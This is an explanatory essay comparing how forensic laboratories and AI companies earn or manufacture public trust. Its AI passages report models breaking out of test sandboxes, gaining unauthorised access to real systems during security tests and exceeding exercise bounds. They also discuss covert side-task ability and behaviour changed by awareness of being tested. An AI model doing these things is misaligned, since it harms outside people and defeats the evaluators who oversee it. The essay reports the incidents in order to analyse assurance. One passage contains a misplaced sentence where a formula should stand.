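# How Expert Institutions Lose and Rebuild Warranted Public Trust: Forensic Science and AI Assurance

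## What do forensic laboratories and AI companies ask the public to take on trust?

Forensic science uses scientific and technical methods to answer questions in legal cases, such as whether a blood sample contains a drug, whose finger left a print on a window, or which gun fired a bullet. Laboratories do this work, much of it for the police, and courts rely on the results when they decide guilt. AI assurance is a much younger field. AI companies and outside evaluators test and audit AI systems, publish reports, and offer the results as evidence that a system is safe or performs as its maker describes.

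Both fields make assurance claims, which are statements that a finding or system meets a stated standard, offered for others to rely on. Examples are "this bullet came from that pistol" and "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low." Hardly anyone who acts on such a claim could repeat the work behind it, so their confidence has to come from what they know about the source. That confidence can be much higher than the source's reliability warrants, or lower.

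### A bullet's path to the witness stand

Suppose a detective in Houston recovers a bullet from a wall and a pistol from a suspect's car. Both go to the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory separate from the police. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes what the center's firearms section does with such evidence.

An examiner first fires the pistol in the laboratory to check that it works and to collect bullets that certainly came from it. These are the known samples, and the bullet from the wall is the unknown sample. The examiner then studies the marks that firing left on a known bullet and the unknown one under a comparison microscope, which shows two objects side by side.

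Some of those marks prove much less than others. A manufacturer decides how many spiral grooves a barrel will have and which way they twist, and every gun of that design leaves the same pattern. Examiners call these class characteristics. Other marks come from accidents of manufacture, such as the changing edge of a cutting tool, and examiners treat these individual characteristics as unique to one gun. Subclass characteristics fall between the two. They are marks that a batch of guns may share because the same tool, in about the same state of wear, shaped them all. A clear disagreement in class characteristics rules the pistol out, but agreement doesn't distinguish it from other pistols of the same design. The case against this pistol therefore depends on the individual marks, and on whether the examiner has mistaken subclass marks for individual ones.

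The examiner then chooses a conclusion. An identification means the individual marks correspond well enough for the examiner to conclude that one gun fired both bullets. An elimination means the marks disagree enough to exclude the pistol. An inconclusive result means the evidence supports neither conclusion. There is no numerical threshold for "well enough". The laboratory concedes in its written definitions that nobody can examine every firearm, and it treats an identification as a judgment that the chance of another gun having made the marks is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility".

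A second examiner then examines the same items, a step the laboratory calls verification. If the two disagree, they follow a written policy for resolving conflicts. The second examiner and a third also review the paperwork and the technical reasoning before the case is complete. These checks guard well against one person's slip, but less well against an error that both examiners' training would lead them to make. The laboratory reports its finding to the detective, and if the case goes to trial, the examiner may testify as an expert witness that the bullet came from the defendant's pistol. Fingerprint work is similar, with a print from the scene as the unknown and the suspect's print as the known.

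### How the finding can be wrong

The ground truth is the correct answer, known to those who set a test but not to those who take it. When Houston's quality staff build a mock case from bullets fired by two pistols, they mark one pistol's bullets with an ultraviolet pen. The examiner cannot see the ink, but the staff can use it to check the answer afterwards. In a real case, no one at the laboratory knows the right answer.

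A false positive is a declared match where there is none, as when an examiner reports an identification for bullets fired by two different pistols of the same model. A false negative is a missed match, as when an examiner reports an elimination for two bullets fired by the same pistol. An inconclusive is harder to classify, because an examiner may properly decline to decide when, for example, the bullets came from a Glock, which has a kind of barrel that tends to mark bullets poorly. Houston counts an inconclusive as an acceptable answer and never as an error, a choice that matters a good deal in calculating an error rate.

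### Why the juror has to judge the witness

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) contrasts measurement by instrument with comparison by eye. When a chemist compares a paint scraping from a wall with the paint on a suspect's car, an instrument measures both, and an outsider can inspect the measurements and the rule for calling them alike. When an examiner compares two bullets or two fingerprints by eye, the examiner mentally judges how similar they are and how similar they must be to match, and outsiders see only the conclusion. A juror could in principle look through the microscope, but that would not help much in checking the conclusion.

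A juror has good reason to ask how often a forensic witness is right. Albright and colleagues recount a courtroom exchange in which a witness claimed an error rate of zero because juries had convicted the defendant in every case where the witness had testified. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the verdicts were correct, although the juries reached them partly by believing the witness.

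Accreditation and proficiency tests look like better credentials. An outside body accredits a laboratory by certifying that it follows a management and technical standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Houston's laboratory, for example, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate covers how the laboratory works, not whether its conclusion about a particular bullet is correct. A proficiency test measures an examiner's skill on samples whose source the test-maker knows. Typically, a commercial vendor sends the laboratory a set of fired bullets, the examiner reports which ones match, and the vendor checks the report against the known answers. Accredited laboratories have to take these tests, but examiners usually know they are being tested, which Neuman and colleagues warn may inflate the scores.

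### One AI safety claim, taken apart

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by the new model in high-stakes settings as low. The risk being rated is misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend.

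Anthropic produces such a rating through a routine similar to the laboratory's. It takes snapshots of a model during training and tests them on set tasks, called evaluations. It also monitors how the model behaves when the company's own staff use it, and brings in some outside testers. After weighing the results, it chooses a word for the rating and publishes it in a system card, the long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the reasoning behind the rating, and later system cards update the report.

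That reasoning consists of eight claims. They include Anthropic's claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such severe misalignment did exist, the company thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also has to claim that it has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. An outsider who relies on the "low" rating is relying on all eight claims, which are graded in words, much as an examiner's "sufficient" is.

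Researchers can test a firearms examiner with bullets whose source they know, but they can't check a rating of catastrophic risk that way. A year without a catastrophe is what one would expect if the risk were low, but it would also be unsurprising if the risk were a good deal higher. An insurer or a hospital that wanted to rely on the rating would therefore have to depend on the quality of the evidence. It would have to believe that the tests were apt, that Anthropic and its partners ran them fairly, that Anthropic reported them fully, and that the results still hold.

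The public must take it on trust that a company's tests are apt, meaning that they bear on the risk being rated. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in one behaviour, but to infer a low risk of catastrophe from it, an outsider must believe that breaking out of test sandboxes resembles the conduct that would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic sometimes doubts the fit of its own tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model released in September, the company classed a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated.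 In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentator's reading of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low but calls ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgment call.

As for fairness, Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, so it designed and graded most of the tests of its own model. Tests also go wrong by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A further worry is that a model, unlike a bullet, may recognise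 a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Of these conditions, full reporting is the hardest for an outsider to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Honest reports can also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search for incidents like the four above covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth incident came to light in August, when staff were assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the miss, but a reader of the July announcement could not have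 spotted it. Readers can see other gaps for themselves. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how far the model's awareness of tests changes its behaviour.

Outside reviewers can close some of these gaps, depending on what they get to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone. In Houston, the equivalent would be a second examiner reading the first one's notes without looking at the bullets.

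The last condition is that the claim is still current, and this rating shows how quickly a claim can go out of date. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low" in the model's system card. (The card's summary at first had "low", and the company corrected it to match the body.) On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the first three security-test incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed an incident of its own. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the bounds of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic then raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent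 disclosures.

None of those incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not refute the June rating, but they do show that the company had been more confident than its evidence allowed. One dated from January, five months before the company wrote "very low". New models also weaken the argument. The August report's first claim is that strong covert abilities are unlikely, but in September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Even the outside contribution to the November card relied on older observations, which METR (2026) dates to 23 September and which describe an early snapshot. They concern the model's ability to do AI research, not its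 alignment.

### Who relies on the claims, and who pays

Detectives, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and jurors all act on a laboratory's finding, and a false positive harms the defendant. Albright and colleagues point out that courts may treat a fingerprint match alone as enough to support a conviction. DNA testing later found no link between hundreds of prisoners and the biological evidence from the crimes for which they had been convicted. In a firearms comparison, a false negative steers investigators away from the right gun and leaves the person who fired it free. Brundage and colleagues name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the people who need to know whether the safeguards promised for AI systems exist. A mistaken identification usually harms the people in one case, whereas a mistaken rating of an AI model affects everyone who uses it. It can also affect people who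 never relied on any claim about the model. The people whom Mythos 5 affected during the British tests had probably never read a system card.

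## What separates earned trust from manufactured trust?

Jurors and insurers who cannot repeat the work behind an assurance claim still have to decide how much to trust the people who make it. The institutions making such claims tend to ask instead how they can win more trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill calls that aim misconceived in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* Her reason, given in an earlier lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), is that trust benefits the person who gives it only when the recipient deserves it. People can trust too much, as the clients of Bernard Madoff did when he ran an enormous investment fraud, or too little, as parents did when they refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because of a false scare. O'Neill would rather improve trustworthiness and the evidence that lets people give or refuse trust intelligently.

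Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether trust is earned or manufactured. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to whole professions, but a patient choosing a doctor needs evidence about that doctor. O'Neill points out that evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to collect than evidence of attitudes, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. An unreliable source therefore has a motive to copy any sign that the public takes as proof of reliability.

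Warranted trust is confidence that matches how reliable a source is and rests on evidence of that reliability. Manufactured trust is confidence produced by signals that would look the same if the source were unreliable. If careless firearms examiners testify as fluently as careful ones, then a juror's trust based on fluency is manufactured, even when the examiner is careful.

### Trust, reliance and interest

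People rely on chairs and the weather without trusting them in any interesting sense. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on his goodwill. Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something and usually leaves them some discretion over how to look after it. A court that accepts a firearms identification gives the examiner a great deal of discretion, since the examiner decides how much agreement between the marks is enough.

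Baier proposes that a trusting relationship is morally decent if it could survive each side's knowing what the other relies on. A laboratory that counts on its examiners' professional pride would probably pass this test, because examiners who learn that others are counting on their pride are likely to take more of it. A laboratory whose good name depends on jurors not knowing how often its examiners err would fail. Baier allows exceptions, such as the public's proper ignorance of some of what its intelligence officers know. She also warns that trust may not survive an examination of its basis even when that basis is sound, which is a reason to expect that measuring error will reduce confidence in some deserving institutions.

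The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that to trust people is to think they have an interest in taking one's own interests seriously, typically because they want the relationship to continue. Baier's account relies on their goodwill instead. By Hardin's standard, a defendant has less reason than a detective to trust a police laboratory, because the laboratory has an interest in satisfying detectives who regularly bring it evidence, while most defendants deal with it once.

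### What a novice can go on

Suppose a juror who knows nothing about firearms hears two experts disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use to choose between them, and finds a weakness in each.

A novice listening to experts argue can't check the truth of many of their statements, which Goldman calls esoteric. But if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted in return, the novice may reasonably infer that this expert knows more. However, a coached witness can also be quick and smooth, and lawyers pay well for witnesses with a convincing manner.

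Counting how many other experts agree seems safer, and Goldman spends most of his effort on showing when it isn't. A guru's hundred disciples add nothing to the guru's opinion, because they would have agreed with it whether it was true or false. Let X and Y be two experts and H the claim that X believes. Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if

Earned trust differs from manufactured trust in that, when an expert institution believes a claim, the public is more likely to believe it too if the claim is true than if it is false.

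If the two probabilities are equal, Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of X, and a novice who already knows X's opinion should ignore Y's. This is true even of someone who follows X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. The philosopher David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does hold wherever the two probabilities are equal, so the dispute is over how often real followers meet that condition. A student who chose a teacher with some care, for example, does not quite meet it. If the second examiner in a firearms laboratory knows the first one's conclusion and would endorse it about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the second signature on the report adds almost no evidence.

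A novice can also look at credentials. These rest on agreement too, since established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods the field considers sound. If the field is wrong about its methods, its credentials won't protect the novice. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

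Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay to study drugs they already think promising. Often both experts have something to gain, so knowing their interests does not help the novice choose between them. The problem is worse when a whole discipline shares a bias, perhaps because its funding depends on making its findings sound strong. The novice then has no unbiased expert to compare with the others.

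Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person today can't check a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day can. A forecaster who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy. But track records can be hard to get. Goldman observes that a juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up the witnesses' past performance.

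Forensic comparisons have a more basic problem than access, because time doesn't reveal the answer as it does with an eclipse. An examiner can testify for thirty years and have no track record in Goldman's sense, only a list of cases in which courts agreed. Someone has to create that record by testing examiners on items of known origin.

### The conditions for public trust

Goldman's novice is choosing between rival experts. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?* (2019), the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus give four necessary conditions for a member of the public to properly trust a scientific claim at all. The scientists must believe the claim and communicate it honestly, without holding back anything crucial. The member of the public must treat the scientists' word as a strong, though not conclusive, reason to believe the claim. The claim must come from reliable research,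 meaning research whose methods give its results a sufficiently high objective probability of being true. And the member of the public must have good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the report honest.

Someone who relies on shoddy research because of misleading evidence has misplaced their trust, even if they aren't to blame, and someone who believes good research for no good reason is just lucky. The reliability of research and the strength of people's reasons for trusting it both come in degrees, so warranted trust does too.

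The good reasons for trust that Irzik and Kurtulmus have in mind are mostly second-hand: the scientists' qualifications, their conflicts of interest, whether they publish in peer-reviewed journals and share their data, and whether other trustworthy experts agree. Goldman's doubts about relying on credentials and the number of experts who agree therefore apply here too. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) would add the criterion that experts should make it easier for laypeople to inquire further. O'Neill's complaint about medical consent forms shows why this might be needed. Doctors have patients sign long documents they cannot follow, and the signatures protect the hospital. The doctors may well be trustworthy, but the process gives patients no usable evidence of it.

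### Audit as a ritual of comfort

Audits exist to give outsiders such second-hand reasons. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that they often provide comfort instead. Auditors can't re-examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system of control, checking whether it has written procedures, keeps records and follows up complaints. This gives the organisation a reason to produce procedures and records that are easy to inspect, regardless of how the work is done. A clean report reassures the public, although the auditors may hardly have looked at the work. When a scandal shows that the auditors missed something, the usual response is more auditing. O'Neill likewise says that people respond to falling trust by recommending "yet a larger dose of accountability".

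The evidence for this is limited. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of his book: that it was centred on the United Kingdom, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (choose cases because they already show the effect in question), and that it lacked a theory of how the effects of auditing persist and change. The second is the most damaging, because cases chosen that way can establish that auditing sometimes turns into ritual but not how often. O'Neill's evidence is weaker still. She observes that accountability grew for twenty or thirty years while polls generally showed falling trust, but much else changed in those decades, and she has already dismissed polls as evidence about who deserves trust.

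In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), the interviewer says the book describes many companies and techniques whose failure nobody effectively recognises, while audits condemn public organisations that most of their participants thought good enough or even flourishing. If that pattern were general, audit verdicts would carry little information about quality, or would even favour worse organisations over better ones.

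### What a pass is worth

Power's complaint about audits and Goldman's point about disciples have the same arithmetic behind them. A check supports trust only as far as sound work passes it more often than unsound work does. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the share of sound work that passes divided by the share of unsound work that passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the effect on a reasonable person's confidence:

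odds that the work is sound, after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 AI systems are sound, and a safety check passes 95 of the sound systems and 90 of the unsound ones. An outsider who knows only that a system belongs to this group should be 50% confident that it is sound. If the system passes, that confidence should rise only to 51%, because 95 of the 185 systems that pass are sound. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. If the check instead passed only five of the unsound systems, the ratio would be 19, and confidence after a pass would rise to 95%.

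In both cases the company can truthfully say that sound systems pass 95% of the time. The cases differ only in how often unsound systems pass. The table keeps the pass rate for sound work at 95% and also includes an outsider who starts out sceptical.

| Unsound work that passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass, starting at 50% | Confidence after a pass, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
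| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 99% | 91% |

The weak check in the top row is still useful to the people running it, because a failure is worth investigating. It fails ten unsound systems and five sound ones, so a system that fails is only 33% likely to be sound. But passing justifies almost no additional trust in the other 185 systems. If their makers print the pass on a certificate and the public's confidence jumps to 90%, nearly all of the jump is manufactured trust.

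Independent reviewers should pass less unsound work, because they don't answer to the people who want a pass and so have less reason to let doubtful work through. Whether they do depends on why the doubtful work was getting through. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of sound work and 20% of unsound work, a ratio of 4.75. A pass then raises the probability that the work is sound from 50% to 83%. If a second reviewer with the same rates and unrelated mistakes also passes the work, the ratios multiply to about 22.6 and the probability rises to 96%. If the second reviewer learned the same faulty method and misses exactly what the first one misses, the probability stays at 83%, even if the two work for different employers.

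Blind testing measures how often unsound work passes a check, without necessarily changing that rate. Staff who know the correct answers mix prepared items into ordinary work and count how many wrong results get through. Suppose an outsider believes that half of all systems are sound and that 95% of sound systems pass a check, but thinks the pass rate for unsound systems is equally likely to be 5% or 90%. The outsider should then be 67% confident that a system that has passed is sound. Once somebody measures the rate, that confidence should rise to 95% if the rate is 5%, or fall to 51% if it is 90%. If the people being tested recognise the test, it measures only how often unsound work passes when everyone is being careful.

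Disclosure lets outsiders use the measured error rate, but it has to include the failures. Suppose an unsound system has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and its maker quietly tries twenty times and announces a pass. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. A sound system would almost certainly pass at least once in twenty attempts, so a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from a sound system as from an unsound one, instead of 19 times. Confidence after the announcement should therefore be 61% instead of 95%, even though the announcement is true. Disclosure is also of limited use without measurement, because an organisation that has never measured its error rate can publish only its procedures, and the organisations Power described already had many of those.

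### Three awkward cases

A body can be reliable and still be trusted by hardly anyone. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British gastroenterologist, and his co-authors suggested, based on twelve patients, that the MMR vaccine might help cause autism. The Medical Research Council, the government agency for medical research, found no evidence of a link. In 2002 about half the British press stories gave Wakefield's claims and the medical consensus equal space, and 32% carried only material against the vaccine. The council was right throughout, but Irzik and Kurtulmus point out that its first two reports contained little that would help a layperson decide whether to believe them. Its 2001 report listed the reviewers' credentials, the criteria for choosing them and their possible conflicts of interest. The council may have been just as reliable before that report, but a parent who read it had far better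 reason to trust the council. Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that parents could have made an informed decision "with some effort". O'Neill, who wants evidence that non-experts can actually use, would probably set a stricter standard.

Distrust of a reliable body can also be reasonable. In the Tuskegee experiments, American doctors misled the Black men they were studying, and Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that African Americans may be justified in demanding more evidence from doctors than other people do. The table column that starts at 10% represents such a group. A check with a ratio of 19 raises most people's confidence to 95% but a wary group's only to 68%, and neither group has made a mistake. The remedy is a stronger check, or several, rather than asking the wary group to be more trusting.

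An unreliable body can also happen to be right. If the police have already found the right pistol 80% of the time, a laboratory that reports a match for every pistol they send will be correct 80% of the time, and it could advertise that figure. But its reports have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a juror who hears of a match knows no more than the detective did before sending the bullet. Irzik and Kurtulmus require the research behind a claim to be reliable for trust to be warranted, so trust in this laboratory is unwarranted even when its reports are correct. Outsiders can learn little from a run of correct verdicts until they compare it with how often the initial suspicions were right.

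A good record can also stop being good evidence when its cause changes. Suppose blind tests over ten years showed a laboratory to be excellent because one exacting supervisor reread every report, and the supervisor has now retired. The record is still accurate, but it supports a prediction only while whatever produced it is still in place. Someone who would be 95% confident in the laboratory if nothing relevant had changed, and 50% confident if something had, should be about 73% confident on learning that the chance of such a change is one half. If the replacement is careless, people who don't know about the retirement have misplaced their trust through no fault of their own, and if the replacement is just as good, they are right partly by luck. An organisation that publishes a record should therefore also publish the conditions behind it, including who did the work and by what method, so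 that outsiders can tell when the record no longer applies. This problem is routine for AI models, because their developers replace them every few months.

### Goodwill and shared values

Someone who sides with Baier could object that this account leaves out trust. It has us rely on a laboratory much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. An error rate is enough for judging a thermometer, but we expect people to care what happens to us, and sometimes to share our view of which mistakes are worst. An error rate doesn't measure either of these.

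Wilholt (2013) points out in *Epistemic Trust in Science* that choosing a method usually means trading off the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results, and the rate at which the method gives any definite result. In a firearms section, these correspond closely to false positives, false negatives and inconclusives. A section that demands more agreement between marks before it reports an identification will accuse fewer innocent people, but it will also miss more guilty ones or decline to answer more often. Choosing between these outcomes is a value judgment that facts about bullets cannot settle. Wilholt holds that expecting colleagues only to follow accepted methods is mere reliance, and that genuine trust requires broad agreement about how to weigh these errors.

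Irzik and Kurtulmus accept part of this. They call the four conditions basic trust and add two for enhanced trust. Where public welfare is at stake, scientists must weigh the possible errors against each other as the public would, and the public must have reason to believe that they do. Irzik and Kurtulmus compare two teaching assistants who each report a student for cheating. Both assistants are honest and competent, but one worries most about accusing the innocent and the other about letting cheaters go free. A professor who shares the first worry will act more readily on the first assistant's report.

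However, they deny that basic trust is mere reliance, because it already depends on scientists' honesty, which no system of penalties can guarantee. Much research, such as work on how stars form, has no consequences for public welfare, so there would be no values to share and, on the objector's view, the public could not trust it. And if the public's view of the risks were biased, the objector would have to call scientists untrustworthy for not sharing the bias. These replies seem good, although the first shows only that honesty matters, which the objector never denied.

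Published error rates also reveal more about a laboratory's value judgements than the objection implies. A laboratory that publishes its false positives, false negatives and inconclusives separately lets readers see how it has balanced them, and a defence lawyer can challenge that balance. A single accuracy figure hides it. Publishing the rates doesn't settle the disagreement, though. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest that parents and public health officials could reasonably have weighed the risks of error about the MMR vaccine differently, since officials are responsible for the whole population and a parent thinks first of one child, whom other people's vaccinations partly protect. They propose forums where citizens and scientists deliberate about such risks together, but concede that enhanced trust may sometimes be missing even when nobody is at fault.

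Goodwill is harder to replace with a number. Baier notes that anyone who leaves another person discretion has to trust that person to some extent, because abuse of discretion is hard to detect. A laboratory could have an excellent error rate on test cases and still bend a result in the one case that a powerful official cares about. Evidence about motives helps predict how people will act when no one can check their work, and the likelihood ratio still applies to it. A careless company can publish a commitment to safety in the same words as a careful one, so the commitment has a ratio close to 1. A full list of reviewers' financial interests, like the one in the Medical Research Council's 2001 report, is harder for a compromised committee to produce. But even a juror who was sure of an examiner's goodwill would need to know how often the examiner makes mistakes.

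## How did forensic science gain confidence it had not earned, and how was it exposed?

By 1985, courts had admitted testimony from hair and fingerprint examiners for decades, although nobody had reliably measured how often those examiners were wrong.

The usual legal test made this easy. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court could admit a scientific technique once it had gained general acceptance in its field, which for bite-mark comparison mostly meant acceptance by the people who practiced it. In *Forensic Science*, the law professor Paul Giannelli (2018) quotes Michael Saks, who objected that a field "may consist of nonsense" and that the test could not even keep out astrology. In 1993 the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision told federal judges to consider testing and error rates as well, and about forty states now follow some version of it. Yet researchers who reviewed reported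 criminal cases found that *Daubert* had not changed how often courts admitted expert testimony.

### What stood in for measurement

Some witnesses cited their years of experience to support their claims. At James Earhart's murder trial in Texas, an FBI examiner told the jury that "21 years experience" allowed him to determine whether bullets had come from the same box of ammunition. In the Massachusetts case of George Perrot, an FBI hair examiner testified that in ten years it had been "extremely rare" to meet samples from two people that the examiner could not tell apart. The examiner already knew that those samples came from different people, and it is easier to find differences between two hairs when one expects them, so the testimony was weaker statistical evidence than it sounded.

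The FBI held its fingerprint identifications to a standard of 100 percent certainty. In *United States v. Havvard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001, an FBI fingerprint expert put the error rate of fingerprint comparison at essentially zero, while conceding a small margin for differences between examiners. That concession undermines the claim, because the identification a jury hears about is an examiner's judgment. In a 1995 arson case, a dog handler testified that his dog was "1000 times" better than a laboratory test at detecting liquids used to start fires. The laboratory had found none in the debris, so his testimony gave the jury a reason to discount the negative result.

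Courts then accepted the techniques by citing one another. In 1976 an Illinois appeals court called matching a suspect's teeth to a bite "a logical extension" of the accepted principle that everyone's teeth are unique. Dentists had used that principle to identify people killed in plane crashes, by comparing up to 32 teeth, including fillings and crowns, with X-rays. A bite mark shows only the edges of six to eight front teeth, in skin that stretches. Later courts relied on such decisions, and some took judicial notice of the technique, treating its reliability as beyond reasonable dispute. As of 2018, Giannelli knew of no reported American decision that had rejected bite-mark testimony.

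Following precedent is sensible if the first court examined the evidence carefully. If it didn't, the later courts are like the disciples in Goldman's example, who would have agreed with their guru whether he was right or wrong. Saks thinks the courts also influenced the dentists, who had doubted that they could identify people from bite marks until judges let them testify.

More sceptical judges had little effect. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* cites an 1882 appeal decision that described hair evidence as "of a most dangerous character". In 1995 a federal judge found the hair evidence against Ron Williamson, who had come within five days of execution in Oklahoma, scientifically unreliable. An appeals court later held that the judge had applied the wrong legal standard, although DNA testing cleared Williamson. In 1999 Kentucky's Supreme Court took judicial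 notice that hair comparison was reliable.

Older forensic techniques also gained credibility from DNA typing, which had itself borrowed credibility from fingerprinting when its inventors called it DNA fingerprinting. By the 2000s, laboratories offered DNA typing alongside comparisons by eye, and few jurors could have known that only DNA typing had a strong scientific basis. In 2002, FBI researchers published a check of old hair comparisons using mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and survives in hair without a root. Of 80 hairs that examiners had associated with someone, nine (11%) came from somebody else. Yet the Justice Department cited this study in 2016 as support for calling hair comparison valid and reliable. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a White House panel, rejected that interpretation the same year.

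### A fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI ran one of the prints through a database of millions of fingerprints, which returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them by eye and identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of the print. A second examiner verified the identification and a unit chief agreed.

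The print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains what went wrong. Examiners rely heavily on the points where a ridge ends or splits, and ten such points lay in much the same arrangement on Daoud's finger and Mayfield's. Such a coincidence is unusual, but searching millions of prints makes finding one more likely.

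After finding those ten points, the examiners began to reason backwards, seeing features in the blurred Madrid print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. They also counted tiny details such as pores, none of which turned out to match Daoud's finger. Under the FBI's own rule, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out an identification, and the whole upper left of the print did not fit Mayfield's. The examiners decided that this area came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. They found explanations for the other differences too. Each was plausible alone, but the Inspector General concluded that an identification needing so many of them could not be certain.

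On 13 April the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI's identification, and that same day the Spanish police announced that they had identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

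Four experts had therefore made the same mistake. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General saw the court expert's agreement as a reason to doubt that loyalty to a colleague had swayed the FBI's verifier. That may be right, but the court's expert also knew the FBI's conclusion before starting work, so both could have gone wrong because they expected a match.

The investigators attributed the failure to reconsider mainly to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. They found that the examiners did not know Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the identification. By the time the Spanish objected, the laboratory knew this and knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have revisited the identification more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman",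 a mild character from washing-machine advertisements.

The mistake came to light because another police force had the evidence and kept looking for the print's owner. If the bag had turned up in Oregon, the FBI might have been the only laboratory working on it, and the court's independent check would have confirmed the mistaken identification.

### Bullets from the same box

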